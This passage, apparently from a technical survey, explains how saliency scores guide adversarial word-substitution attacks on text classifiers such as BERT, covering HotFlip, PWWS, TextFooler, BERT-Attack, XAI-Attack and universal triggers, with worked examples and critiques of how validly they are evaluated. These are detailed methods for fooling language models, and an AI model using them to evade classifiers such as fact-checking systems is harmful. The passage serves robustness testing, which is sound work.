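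An attacker using Integrated Gradients would pick the right pair of words but could still fail, because the first edit leaves the output at 1 and a search that keeps only edits with an immediate effect would discard it. Recomputing the deletion scores after the first edit also solves the problem, because "gripping" scores 1 once "superb" is gone. This requires about W more runs for every edit.

Some variants of Integrated Gradients lose its advantage here. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) scores each word along a separate path, on which only that word changes from the mask token to its real value. By completeness, the score equals the change in output from masking that word, apart from any rescaling. In the example, the score is 0, the same as with deletion, but it takes many more model runs to compute than deletion does.

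### How much the settings matter

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) tested the methods on models known to rely on particular tokens. The researchers inserted artificial tokens into the training texts of three classification datasets, so that one token, or a pair of tokens, determined the label. The trained models were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts where only the planted tokens revealed the label, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The researchers then measured each method's precision, the share of its top-ranked tokens that were planted. The table gives the range of precision over nine combinations of dataset and planted rule, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence.

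| Method and setting | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Mean of the gradient's components | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-token baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.14–0.79 | 0.67–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

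The gradient norm, which needs the least computation, did best on BERT but was unreliable on the LSTM. Using the mean of the gradient's components instead of its length ruined the scores, presumably because positive and negative components cancel out. The results come from a single training run per model, and a planted shortcut token is a much cruder cue than most of what a model learns. Still, the results justify trying the gradient norm first on a BERT-style classifier, and planting a shortcut to check the scoring method on any other design.

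The tester can compute saliency scores for a probability or for the raw score behind it, called a logit. When a model is very confident, its probabilities may barely change even if the logits change a lot, as the temperature example showed. Bastings and colleagues found that the choice hardly affected the gradient methods, but that Integrated Gradients on BERT mostly did better with logits. The Integrated Gradients figures in the table use logits. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) also computes its masking scores from logits. However, a single logit can fall without affecting the prediction if the rival logits fall too.

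Extractive question-answering models have two outputs, one for the answer's start and one for its end. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) explains them separately. *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (2024) instead scores each word of the passage by how much removing it lowers the log probability of the whole answer, which gives a single ranking. Long generated answers require further choices because each token has its own probability.

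Integrated Gradients compares the text with a baseline, so a baseline that carries information distorts every score. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend zero embeddings for text, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* argues against using the padding token, which fills up short inputs, because its embedding is untrained and may happen to be close to that of a real word. The mask token has replaced many different words during training, so it should be more neutral.

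Measurements support using the mask token as the baseline for models that have one. The output at the baseline should be near zero, and for texts of 25 tokens or more, Sinha Roy and Kundu obtained 0.05 to 0.08 with the mask token and 0.69 to 1.12 with padding. For models without a mask token, such as GPT, they suggest zeros or padding, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that such a model was never trained to treat either as missing information. Running two baselines and comparing the rankings is a sensible precaution.

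The baseline should replace only the words under study. Mudrakarta and colleagues emptied the question but kept the image, table or passage. They left out visual questions that got the same answer with an empty question, because the scores are uninformative if the baseline and the real input give the same prediction. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) likewise keeps the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, so that those tokens score zero.

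Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of F(x) − F(x′), though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. To check completeness, they advise comparing the sum with this difference and adding steps if the two disagree. In the two-word example, five steps give each word a score of 0.4, because only the first two steps fall on the slope. The total is 0.8 instead of 1, a gap of 20%. With 25 steps, each word scores 0.48 and the gap shrinks to 4%.

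Passing the check shows that the sum is accurate, but not that the baseline was neutral or that the scores went to the right words. Bastings and colleagues found little gain in precision from going beyond 100 steps. The check is harder to pass for variants that bend the path towards real words. Sinha Roy and Kundu's variant had a median gap of 19% to 20% on SQuAD, although it did slightly better than ordinary Integrated Gradients when they masked the highest-scoring tokens.

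When the tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, Yoo and colleagues average the tokens' gradient norms, while Tuck and Verma add them. The choice can reverse the ranking of two words. A word of three tokens with norms of 0.2 each scores 0.6 by addition and 0.2 by averaging, so only addition ranks it above a one-token word that scores 0.5. Addition favours words that the tokenizer splits, which are often rare. For Integrated Gradients, addition is the natural choice because it preserves completeness.

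### Why attention weights are a doubtful substitute

Each layer of a transformer, the design behind BERT and GPT, builds a token's new vector partly from a weighted average of other tokens' vectors. These weights, called attention, are positive and sum to 1, and anyone with white-box access can read them after running the model once, so they seem usable as saliency scores without further computation.

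One problem is that a weight reveals nothing about the vector it multiplies. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write the contribution of token j to an attention layer's output at position i as

c_ij = α_ij × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, v_j),

where α_ij is the attention weight, v_j the vector it multiplies and o_i the output. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 adds less than one with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2, if both point the same way. The first token of a text often gets a great deal of attention and contributes very little. Cunningham and Cirone removed tokens from models of seven to eight billion parameters in the order given by four measures of importance, and raw attention was the worst guide. A further difficulty is that in later layers each vector already mixes in information from other words, so attention to a position is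 not the same as attention to the word there.

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) compared the weights with gradient and deletion scores. As *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recounts, the weights often did not correlate with these scores, and quite different weights could often produce the same prediction. Critics replied that this does not rule out every use of attention as an explanation. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) took a middle position, concluding that attention is a noisy guide to importance and that gradient-based rankings often predict effects better. Most of this work used older classifiers with a single attention mechanism.

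Later experiments on language models are consistent with that middle position. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), words that a deletion test identified as influential received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention, yet suppressing the words with the most attention worked poorly. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% in small models and saw little or no overall benefit. They verified the increase only over short distances, so the result is suggestive at most.

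Attention can be useful after calibration. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) used deletion experiments to learn how much weight to give each attention head (one of the parallel attention calculations within a layer). Their scores matched those from many deletions with much less computation, but this result does not cover uncalibrated attention.

### Choosing a method

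| Situation | Method | Model runs for W words | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights available, many or long texts | Gradient norm | 1 forward, 1 backward | Misses words where the output is flat |
| Weights available, quick estimate of direction needed | Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Same, and poor results on BERT |
| Weights available, looking for neglected or redundant words | Integrated Gradients | m forward and backward, usually 20–300 | Unsuitable baseline |
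| Probabilities only | Deletion or unknown token | W + 1 | Redundant words score zero |
| Labels only | LIME | N, preferably 1,000 or more | Sampling noise, poor linear fit |
| Short text, words that work in combination | SHAP | 2^W exactly, or about W per sampled order | Cost, unnatural fragments |

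## Replacing the highest-scoring words

### The greedy ranked attack

The simplest way to turn saliency scores into test inputs is to replace words one at a time, starting with the highest score, until the model answers wrongly. For a classifier, the steps are:

1. Score every word and sort the words from highest to lowest. Drop function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.
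2. Take the next word on the list and collect possible replacements.
3. Discard replacements that violate a constraint, such as those that are a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining replacement into the text and run the model.
5. If any replacement makes the model answer wrongly, stop. If several do, return the text most similar to the original.
6. Otherwise, keep the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct answer, if any does, and return to step 2. If no words are left, the attack has failed.

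Jin and colleagues' TextFooler follows these steps. In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "a gripping and clever film" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The deletion scores are 0.40 for "gripping", 0.22 for "clever" and 0.03 for "film". Replacing "gripping" with "thrilling" lowers the probability to 0.90, while "absorbing" lowers it to 0.71, so the attack keeps "absorbing". Replacing "clever" with "canny" then lowers the probability to 0.44, and the attack stops without trying "film".

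The method is greedy because it takes the best edit at each word and never reconsiders it, which can leave unnecessary edits in the text. In the example, "canny" might have been enough by itself, and running the model once more with "gripping" restored would show whether it was. *SEP-Attack* (2026) adds a step that restores original words to bring the altered text closer to the original.

Ranking the words only once saves a great deal of computation. For W words with T replacements each, the attack tests at most W × T altered texts after the ranking. A greedy search that retests every word after each edit can need on the order of W² × T, according to Yoo and colleagues. For 150 words with ten replacements each, these figures are 1,500 and 225,000. Genetic and swarm searches also usually take more queries than the ranked attack.

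### Where to edit and what to put there

Saliency can guide which words an attack replaces, what it replaces them with, or both. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) uses LIME scores to choose which words to replace and takes the replacements from a thesaurus. In *Smart Lexical Search for Label Flipping Adversial Attack*, Gutiérrez-Megías, Jiménez-Zafra and colleagues (2024) also use explanation methods to find the words to alter in disinformation data. HotFlip uses the gradient for both choices.

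Attacks lowered accuracy more when they replaced the most important words first, but the size of the advantage varied between experiments. When Jin and colleagues picked words at random instead of by importance, BERT's accuracy under attack on the SNLI sentence pairs rose from 4.0% to 59.2%. But they held the share of changed words fixed, which put the random order at a disadvantage because it usually needs more edits. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) let the share vary and found a smaller gap on MNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs. Accuracy under attack was 7.9% with the most important words first, 20.2% in random order and 27.2% with the least important words first. The random order also changed 12.2% of the words, compared with 8.8% when the most important came first.

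### HotFlip: one gradient for both decisions

HotFlip estimates how much a swap will change the loss from the gradient g at the old word's embedding:

ΔL ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g.

Suppose that embeddings have only two dimensions, the gradient is (0.8, −0.3) and the old word's embedding is (1.0, 0.5). One candidate has the embedding (1.5, 0.4) and another has (0.2, −0.9). The estimates are

(0.5, −0.1) · (0.8, −0.3) = 0.40 + 0.03 = +0.43

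(−0.8, −1.4) · (0.8, −0.3) = −0.64 + 0.42 = −0.22.

The attacker wants to raise the loss, so the first candidate looks better. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for every position, after which scoring every possible swap takes only multiplication.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from the old word to the new one. Suppose instead that the loss curves upwards, so the true change is the estimate plus half the squared length of the step. The first step has a squared length of 0.26, so the true change is 0.43 + 0.13 = +0.56. The second has a squared length of 2.60, so the true change is −0.22 + 1.30 = +1.08. HotFlip ranked the second candidate lower, but it would have raised the loss almost twice as much.

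Even with an accurate estimate of how much a swap raises the loss, the attacker can't tell whether the answer will change, and so has to run the model on the swaps with the highest estimates. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. If p is 0.90, the loss is 0.105, and raising it by 0.43 lowers p only to 0.59, so a model choosing between two classes would still be right.

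To make several edits, Ebrahimi and colleagues recompute the gradient after each swap and use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising altered texts at every step instead of just one. When they edited characters, changing at most 10% of the text, the attack fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of items, counting only errors the classifier made with at least 90% confidence.

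Their results for whole words were very different. They required the original word and its replacement to be the same part of speech and to have embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they ruled out function words and other forms of the same word. They found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. The two experiments used different models and data, but the constraints probably explain much of the gap. Without such constraints, the gradient often selects words that make no sense in the sentence. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that HotFlip's swaps tend to be incoherent, while swaps proposed by a masked language model are much more readable and can still succeed.

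### PWWS and TextFooler

The PWWS ranking, short for probability weighted word saliency, comes from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. If S_i is a word's unknown-token saliency and ΔP_i is the largest drop in the probability of the correct label that any synonym causes, the word's score is

H_i = [exp(S_i) / Σ_k exp(S_k)] × ΔP_i.

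The attack then inserts each word's most damaging synonym, in order of H, until the label changes.

Suppose a text has only two words. The first has a saliency of 0.40, but its best synonym lowers the probability by only 0.05. The second has a saliency of 0.10 and a synonym that lowers the probability by 0.30. Their softmax weights are 0.57 and 0.43, so H is 0.57 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03 for the first word and 0.43 × 0.30 ≈ 0.13 for the second. PWWS therefore replaces the second word first, although ranking by saliency alone would put the first word ahead. The drop in probability usually affects the order more than saliency does, because saliencies in one text can differ by at most 1, which limits the ratio between two softmax weights to about 2.7, whereas one drop can easily be ten times another.

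Ren and colleagues' comparison supports giving the replacement so much influence. They attacked a convolutional network, an older kind of classifier, on long film reviews from the IMDB dataset. Replacing words with random synonyms reduced its accuracy from 86.6% to 45.4%. Choosing the best synonym for each word, in reading order, reduced accuracy to 10.0%. Ordering the words by saliency reduced it only slightly further, to 9.6%. PWWS reduced it to 5.5% while replacing only 3.8% of the words, compared with 14.4% for saliency order.

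TextFooler instead ranks words by deletion score alone. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability. For each word, TextFooler takes up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and removes those with a different part of speech. It then compares the whole sentence before and after the swap.

The table shows the original papers' results on IMDB. The last two rows are for BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), an attack that can insert words as well as replace them.

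| Attack | Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS, 2019 | Convolutional network | 86.6% | 5.5% | 3.8% | – |
| TextFooler, 2019 | BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack, 2020 | BERT | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| BAE, replacement only, 2020 | BERT | 85.0% | 46.0% | – | – |
| BAE, replacement and insertion, 2020 | BERT | 85.0% | 16.0% | – | – |

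These figures are too old to show how robust current models are, and they are also a poor basis for ranking the attacks. When Garg and Ramakrishnan ran TextFooler on their own BERT classifier, accuracy under attack was 32.0%, more than twice what Jin and colleagues had reported.

### Sources of replacements

WordNet is a lexical database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. PWWS pools the synonyms of all the senses, which causes many errors. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of "I highly recommend it" in a review. WordNet lists "commend" for this sense of "recommend" and "urge" for another. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements by PWWS in news items and found that only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% came from a different sense. Software assigned the senses,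 so the percentages are approximate.

PWWS also replaces names with others of the same type, such as one place with another. The new name must never occur in training texts that share the input's correct label. This replacement may be harmless when classifying news by topic, but in question answering it would change the facts.

Alzantot and colleagues and TextFooler both take replacements from counter-fitted embeddings, which are word vectors reprocessed so that synonyms are close together and antonyms far apart. These embeddings cover many words and mostly avoid opposites, but each word has the same neighbours in every sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that such a method may produce "broke" as a replacement for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor".

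Masked language models take the rest of the sentence into account when suggesting replacements. BAE masks a word and uses BERT to predict replacements, which fit the grammar but not necessarily the meaning. For example, BERT may well replace "good" with "bad" in "the food was good". BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible so that BERT's suggestions stay closer to it. This also lets a single run of BERT produce candidates for every position. Li and colleagues still had to filter out antonyms for sentiment classification. One of their published successes changed "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend", which is grammatical but no longer reads as a clear endorsement.

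Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced in news items and sorted the top 30 candidate replacements from each source by kind. The table gives the average number of each kind.

| Source | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
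| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The last column overstates the problem because it includes any word that WordNet doesn't list as a synonym, even if the word would fit the sentence. Chiang and Lee did not have people rate these words. But with so few true synonyms available, an attack depends heavily on its filters.

WordNet is the easiest source to check, if the tester restricts it to the right sense. Masked models give more fluent text, which makes their errors harder to spot. Some attacks combine sources. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that process images and text together, uses counter-fitted embeddings for the words they cover and BERT-Attack's method for the rest.

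### Constraints, and what gets past them

Together with the permitted edits, the constraints define the search space, which is the set of altered texts that an attack may produce. The most common constraints are:

- **Part of speech.** A noun may replace only a noun, and so on.
- **Word similarity.** The embeddings of the old and new words must have a cosine similarity above a threshold.
- **Sentence similarity.** An encoder, usually the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each text into a single vector, and the two vectors must be similar enough. BAE requires a cosine similarity of 0.8.
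- **Share of words changed.** BERT-Attack, for example, edits only a set percentage of the words, taken from the top of the ranking.

A replacement can pass such filters and still reverse the meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) describe a TextFooler attack on a review that praised a film as "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". The attack replaced "riveting" with "baffling", "romantic" with "sappy" and "ride" with "motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, so the attack counted as a success. "Riveting" and "baffling" are both adjectives, and the rest of the sentence is the same, but the edited review is no longer positive, so the classifier had reason to change its label.

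A cap on the number of edits doesn't prevent this, since a single word can be enough. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, PWWS changed one token in a long negative review, the reviewer's rating, from "1/10" to "7", and the classifier then labelled the review positive.

Sentence encoders miss such changes because the two texts share nearly all their words. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per news item and found that antonyms reduced the similarity about as little as synonyms did. With random common words, the similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or more, while attacks often set the similarity threshold at 0.85 or lower. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that inserting words as well as replacing them raised BAE's average similarity scores, but readers identified the original sentiment less often on all three datasets tested with people.

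The sentence filter should always compare each new text with the original. TextFooler's description does this, but its published pseudocode compares each new text with the previous altered version, so every edit could pass the filter while the text drifted far from the original.

Word similarity is better at excluding antonyms. Chiang and Lee found that word similarity computed with counter-fitted embeddings separated antonyms from true synonyms almost perfectly. It did little to exclude synonyms of the wrong sense, and other forms of the same word often scored higher than true synonyms. A grammar checker is meant to catch wrong forms, but when Chiang and Lee made an average of 4.37 verbs per text ungrammatical, the popular checker LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per text.

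Stricter thresholds improve the adversarial texts but eliminate most of the successful attacks. Morris and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on IMDB fell from 85.0% to 13.9%, while people's average agreement that the edits preserved the meaning rose from 3.41 to 4.06 out of 5. The success rate rose to 87.1% when they removed only the word threshold and to 45.0% when they removed only the sentence threshold, so word similarity was the most restrictive filter.

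Most of TextFooler's apparent success therefore depended on lenient filters. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated that 96% to 99% of the word-substitution attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. More recently, *AtomEval* (2026) tested rewritten claims on fact-checking systems and found that filtering for similarity and fluency often left the success rate much closer to the unfiltered rate than to the rate after checking whether each rewrite still made the same claim. People still need to check adversarial examples, whatever thresholds the filters use.

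### Signs that a step has gone wrong

Most faults are easy to find if the tester logs each word's score, the number of candidates before and after each filter, and the effect of each edit on the model's output. Some faults depend on software settings. For example, TextAttack's ranked attack can be set to try only the first N words of a long text, according to its *Search Methods API Reference*. TextAttack also advises against directly comparing its ready-made attacks, because their constraints differ and a higher success rate may only reflect looser constraints.

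| Sign | Likely fault | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all saliency scores are zero | Probabilities are too close to 1 | Rescale them or use logits |
| Articles and punctuation top the list | No filter for function words, or an unsuitable baseline | Compare with a second scoring method |
| HotFlip's estimates often have the wrong sign | Swaps are too far apart in the embedding space | Run the model on more candidates |
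| Most words have no replacements left | Filters are too strict, or lookups fail on capitals or split words | Count candidates after each filter |
| Most successes change only a plural or a tense | Similarity threshold favours forms of the same word | Exclude words with the same stem |
| Successes cluster on names, numbers or negations | Edits are changing the facts | Protect these words |
| The attack never edits the end of a long text | A word limit cuts off the ranking | Raise the limit |
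| Success jumps with a new source or threshold | The search space has grown | Rerun both attacks with the same constraints |

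## Finding words that mislead a model on many inputs

A ranked attack works on one text at a time, so if replacing "gripping" changes the model's classification of a review, the cause may be the word itself or the words around it. A tester who pools scores or gradients over a dataset can find words that push the model towards the same answer almost wherever they appear. Such words often point to a spurious cue, a pattern that correlates with a label in the training data but is irrelevant to the right answer.

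### Averaging saliency scores over a dataset

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, looked for spurious cues by averaging each word's saliency score over every sentence that contains it. They used BERT's attention weights as scores, although Integrated Gradients worked about as well. A word that occurs only once or twice can have a high average by accident, so they ranked words by

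log(I) − λ / log(1 + c),

where I is the word's normalised average, c is how often it occurs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 8 and natural logarithms, a word seen once loses 11.5 and a word seen a thousand times loses 1.2.

Averages alone detect spurious cues poorly, because words a model should rely on also score high. On SST-2, a dataset of short texts from film reviews, the highest-scoring words included "terrific" and "heartfelt". Crowd workers judged only 2% of the top 50 words to be spurious.

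Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore added two checks. First, they ran the same model on a second dataset and kept only the words that mattered in one dataset but not the other. "Good" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, while "Spielberg" should matter only for films. This check also keeps legitimate words specific to one subject, such as "delicious", so they then replaced each remaining word with synonyms and kept it only if the model's accuracy changed noticeably. In one negative product review, changing "bread" to "loaf" made the prediction positive. After both checks, 32% of the top 50 words on SST-2 were spurious, and 56% on Yelp. On reviews of kitchen products, 78% were spurious with averaging alone and 100% after the checks, including many brand names such as "Cuisinart".

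The comparison between datasets fails if both contain the same cue. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, point out that this often happens when the cue comes from a method of collecting labels that the datasets share. Faults in the scoring method also affect the averages. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, the name "eastwood" in a film review had the highest score of any word by gradient norm, the lowest by LIME and a middling one by Integrated Gradients. A list of single words also can't reveal a cue made of several words, such as the rating "3 out of 10", because "3" is not a cue on its own.

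### XAI-Attack: starting from the model's mistakes

Bayer and colleagues take their candidate words only from the model's errors. Their method, XAI-Attack, needs labelled texts that the model has not trained on, and the only output it needs from the model is its predicted labels.

1. Run the model on the held-out texts and separate the wrong predictions from the right ones.
2. Explain each wrong prediction with LIME or SHAP, and take the word that most strongly supports the wrong class.
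3. Optionally, filter out words that may really change the correct label.
4. Put each remaining word in front of the texts that the model got right. Every text whose predicted label changes becomes an adversarial example.

The explanation only has to suggest candidates, because the last step tests each word on many texts.

There are two filters for the third step. The count filter discards a word that changes the prediction for more than 30% of a class, on the assumption that such a powerful word probably changes the meaning. The indicator filter also uses explanations of the correct predictions, and discards a word that is the main evidence for more than 1% of them in a class.

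Bayer and colleagues mostly attacked DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The table shows some of the words they found on SST-2 and considered neutral in meaning. The last column gives the share of training examples containing the word that have the label the word pushes the model towards.

| Word | Direction of change | Predictions changed | Negative / positive training examples | Share with that label |
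|---|---|---|---|---|
| strain | to negative | 1,511 | 70 / 36 | 66% |
| slaps | to negative | 849 | 52 / 23 | 69% |
| pedestrian | to negative | 778 | 13 / 3 | 81% |
| earnest | to positive | 397 | 42 / 96 | 70% |
| innocence | to positive | 346 | 17 / 28 | 62% |
| provides | to positive | 260 | 3 / 63 | 95% |

Bayer and colleagues attribute the effect of "strain" to the classifier learning the imbalance in the training data. The table only partly supports this. Among the words that push towards negative, "strain" has the weakest imbalance but by far the largest effect, and among those that push towards positive, "provides" has the strongest imbalance but the smallest effect. The meaning of the words probably matters too. A critic who calls a film "pedestrian" means that it is dull, and "strain" is also unflattering, so the model may have been right to treat both as mildly negative. The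 error is that one such word, added to the start of an otherwise favourable text, can outweigh the rest of it.

The same word can produce both valid and invalid adversarial examples. "Enjoy", for instance, occurs in 512 positive training examples and 98 negative ones. When Bayer and colleagues put it in front of "not only unfunny , but downright repellent", the classifier's prediction changed to positive. A reader would still call that text negative, so the example is valid. Putting "enjoy" in front of "but it could have been worse" also changed the prediction to positive, but this example is invalid because "enjoy but it could have been worse" reads as lukewarm praise.

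For one pair of questions, whether the adversarial example was valid depended on which question the word was added to. The model correctly classified "What is abstract class and methods?" and the same question ending in "in java" as not duplicates. Adding "Java" to the first question changed the prediction to "duplicate", but the two questions then had the same meaning, so the new prediction was correct. Adding "Java" to the second question, which already mentioned it, also changed the prediction to "duplicate", this time incorrectly.

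### Human judgements and transfer to other models

To find out how many examples were valid, Bayer and colleagues had two people label 100 original and 100 attacked texts for each task. They also ran the attacked texts through a second DistilBERT, a BERT and a RoBERTa (a BERT-style model trained for longer on more data). All the tasks come from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The task in QQP is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, and in RTE and MNLI whether one sentence follows from another. MNLI has two test sets, one from the same kinds of sources as its training data and one from different kinds. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

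| Task | People, original texts | People, attacked texts | Second DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.9 | 75.3 | 19.4 | 34.2 | 61.8 |
| RTE | 91.5 | 96.0 | 61.4 | 68.8 | 42.9 |
| QQP | 85.5 | 73.4 | 33.0 | 47.7 | 76.5 |
| QNLI | 89.9 | 78.4 | 38.6 | 60.9 | 69.6 |
| MNLI, same sources | 79.8 | 78.3 | 26.7 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| MNLI, different sources | 76.3 | 83.3 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 60.6 |

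Bayer and colleagues conclude that the attack rarely changes the meaning. The results on RTE and MNLI support this, but on the other three tasks people's accuracy fell by about 12 points. With 100 texts per group, chance could explain part of a gap on one task, but it is unlikely to explain similar gaps on three. The examples had already passed the indicator filter, which evidently misses a lot. On SST-2 it let through words such as "terrific" and "charmless", which Bayer and colleagues had to exclude by hand when they looked for neutral words.

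The attacks transferred best to the second DistilBERT and worst, on most tasks, to RoBERTa. On QQP, RoBERTa agreed with the given labels slightly more often than people did, so those examples don't show a weakness in RoBERTa. The transfer on RTE is also doubtful, because the second DistilBERT scored 61.4% on the attacked texts, while an ordinarily trained DistilBERT scored only 58.8% on ordinary RTE. Bayer and colleagues don't report how the other models did on the same texts before the insertion, so readers can't tell transfer from ordinary error.

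### What the retraining results isolate

Bayer and colleagues also added their adversarial examples to the training data and tested the retrained models on Adversarial GLUE. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built this benchmark by applying 14 attack methods to GLUE tasks and having people check the results. They removed about 90% of the generated examples because they were invalid or ambiguous. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Unless otherwise noted in the row, the words come from LIME and are placed at the front without filtering.

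| Added training examples | SST-2 | RTE | QQP | QNLI | MNLI, same sources | MNLI, different sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 59.5 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| XAI-Attack | 45.9 | 80.2 | 78.2 | 65.5 | 57.9 | 38.3 |
| XAI-Attack, indicator filter | 45.3 | 64.2 | 73.1 | 62.8 | 58.7 | 43.8 |
| XAI-Attack, random positions | 50.7 | 69.1 | 71.8 | 56.1 | 48.8 | 36.4 |
| XAI-Attack with SHAP | 39.2 | 46.9 | 56.4 | 50.7 | 37.2 | 30.9 |
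| BAE | 44.6 | 54.3 | 74.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 42.6 | 55.6 | 61.5 | 63.5 | 49.6 | 41.4 |

The largest gain was on question pairs, where accuracy rose from 55.1% to 78.2%. According to Hugging Face's *Add adv_qqp data files*, this test set has only 78 examples, so the number of correct answers rose from 43 to 61. Retraining on BAE's examples, which involve no LIME explanations, gave 58 correct answers. Most of the improvement on this task therefore came from training on some kind of adversarial example, and the particular choice of words added little.

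The row for random positions uses the words that LIME chose and randomises only where they go, so it isn't a control for the saliency scores. Random positions did better than prefixing on SST-2 and worse on the other five tasks, which suggests that position matters but doesn't show whether the choice of words does. The SHAP row comes closer to testing that, because it changes how the method picks the words. SHAP did worse than LIME on every task and worse than adding no examples on RTE and QNLI. However, different words also produce different numbers of adversarial examples, and the larger set may have been more useful for training simply because it was larger. A proper control would insert randomly chosen words and match the number of training examples.

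The test sentences are also a problem because Wang, Xu and colleagues built their automatic attacks from the GLUE development sets, and Bayer and colleagues generated their training examples from the same sets. The baseline model trained on those sets too, but a model retrained with XAI-Attack may see the same sentence many times, each time with a different word in front and the correct label attached. It could do well on the benchmark partly by memorizing the sentences. The RTE result suggests this kind of memorization, since 80.2% on adversarial examples is far higher than the 58.8% that DistilBERT scores on ordinary, unseen RTE sentences.

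Retraining with the indicator filter lowered accuracy on standard GLUE only slightly, from 90.4% to 90.3% on SST-2, 58.8% to 57.0% on RTE, 90.3% to 89.2% on QQP and 88.1% to 87.1% on QNLI. Bayer and colleagues attribute the drop to cues shared by the training and validation data. For example, all three validation texts containing "strain" are negative, so a model that stops relying on the word gains nothing on them.

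### Universal triggers: one phrase for every input

XAI-Attack can only find words that already occur in misclassified texts. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, instead search the whole vocabulary for a phrase that produces a chosen wrong answer on as many inputs as possible. They look for the trigger t that minimises

E_x [ L(y*, f(t; x)) ],

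the average over inputs x of the loss for the target answer y* when t stands in front of x. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a filler such as "the the the" in front of every text in a batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each trigger position and average it over the batch.
3. Use HotFlip's estimate to rank every word in the vocabulary as a replacement at each position.
4. Run the model on the best candidates, keep those that lower the loss most, and continue with the next batch.

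Averaging makes the trigger universal. Suppose one candidate changes the estimated loss by −0.9, +0.5 and +0.3 on three texts, and another changes it by −0.3, −0.2 and −0.4. An attack on the first text alone would choose the first candidate, but the search chooses the second because its average change is −0.30, compared with −0.03 for the first.

On SST-2, Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from their search and found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when added to them. On SNLI, adding the word "nobody" to the start of the second sentence made one model predict a contradiction for 99.4% of the sentence pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first.

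Some of that effect may be legitimate, since the successful triggers "nobody" and "never" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports the same problem for fact-checking models. Of 18 leading triggers, 8 were negation words, and the attack became weaker when the search also had to preserve the claim's meaning.

### Triggers against question answering

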